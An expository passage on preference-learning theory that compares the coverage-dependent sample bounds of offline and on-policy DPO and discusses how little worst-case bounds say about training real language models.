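No change to the loss can add information that the dataset lacks. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from $n$ comparisons of the initial policy's responses. In the worst case, the remaining error, measured as $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi]$, shrinks no faster than $C/n$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. The bound applies to χPO and pessimistic methods as well as DPO.

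On-policy DPO avoids the bound by sampling new pairs from the current model in every round and having them labelled. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one and covers it better. The next batch is therefore more informative and brings the policy closer still. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best parameters takes on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, whereas offline training takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. If $C$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, that is about 4,600 comparisons instead of 10 million, ignoring constants.

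The proof assumes that the logits are linear in known features, that the best policy is in this class, and that a labeller follows the true Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. The initial coverage still determines how large a batch has to be, so on-policy sampling cannot make up for a reference policy that reveals almost nothing about good answers. The paper also describes a way to choose informative pairs from the features beforehand, which removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. In the paper's experiments on language models, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

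Even a little on-policy data may help. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were of lower quality, the same replacement raised the score only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### From worst cases to ordinary training

The bounds give almost no information about the size of these effects in a language model. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ in the χPO theorem is about $9 \times 10^{10}$. For the easiest target, a policy no more than 0.1 worse than the reference itself, with $R = 1$ and $V = 2$, the theorem requires about $2 \times 10^{15}$ comparisons even if the hidden constant is 1. Pan and colleagues had about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Counting every setting of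 the parameters is crude, and a finer measure of the network's complexity would lower the requirement, but it would have to lower it by a factor of tens of billions to match a dataset of that size.

Coverage has a similar problem with long text, because ratios multiply from token to token. If a better policy has a coverage coefficient of 1.1 at each position, independently of what came before, its coefficient over 200 tokens is about 190 million. Training on whole responses often works even though a coefficient that large would make it look hopeless.

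The theorems are more useful for predicting which changes help. A penalty on the model's own samples, a stronger divergence and fresh comparisons all did better than plain DPO in the experiments above. These results support the theorems only moderately, because the first two changes also keep the model closer to where it started, which would help against most kinds of damage.

The negative results also do not show that an ordinary run will end badly, since gradient descent may never come near the terrible policies constructed in them. Poor coverage alone is not enough to ruin offline DPO, because the Tülu model had poor coverage and its AlpacaEval score still rose from 12.7% before DPO to 36.5% after it.
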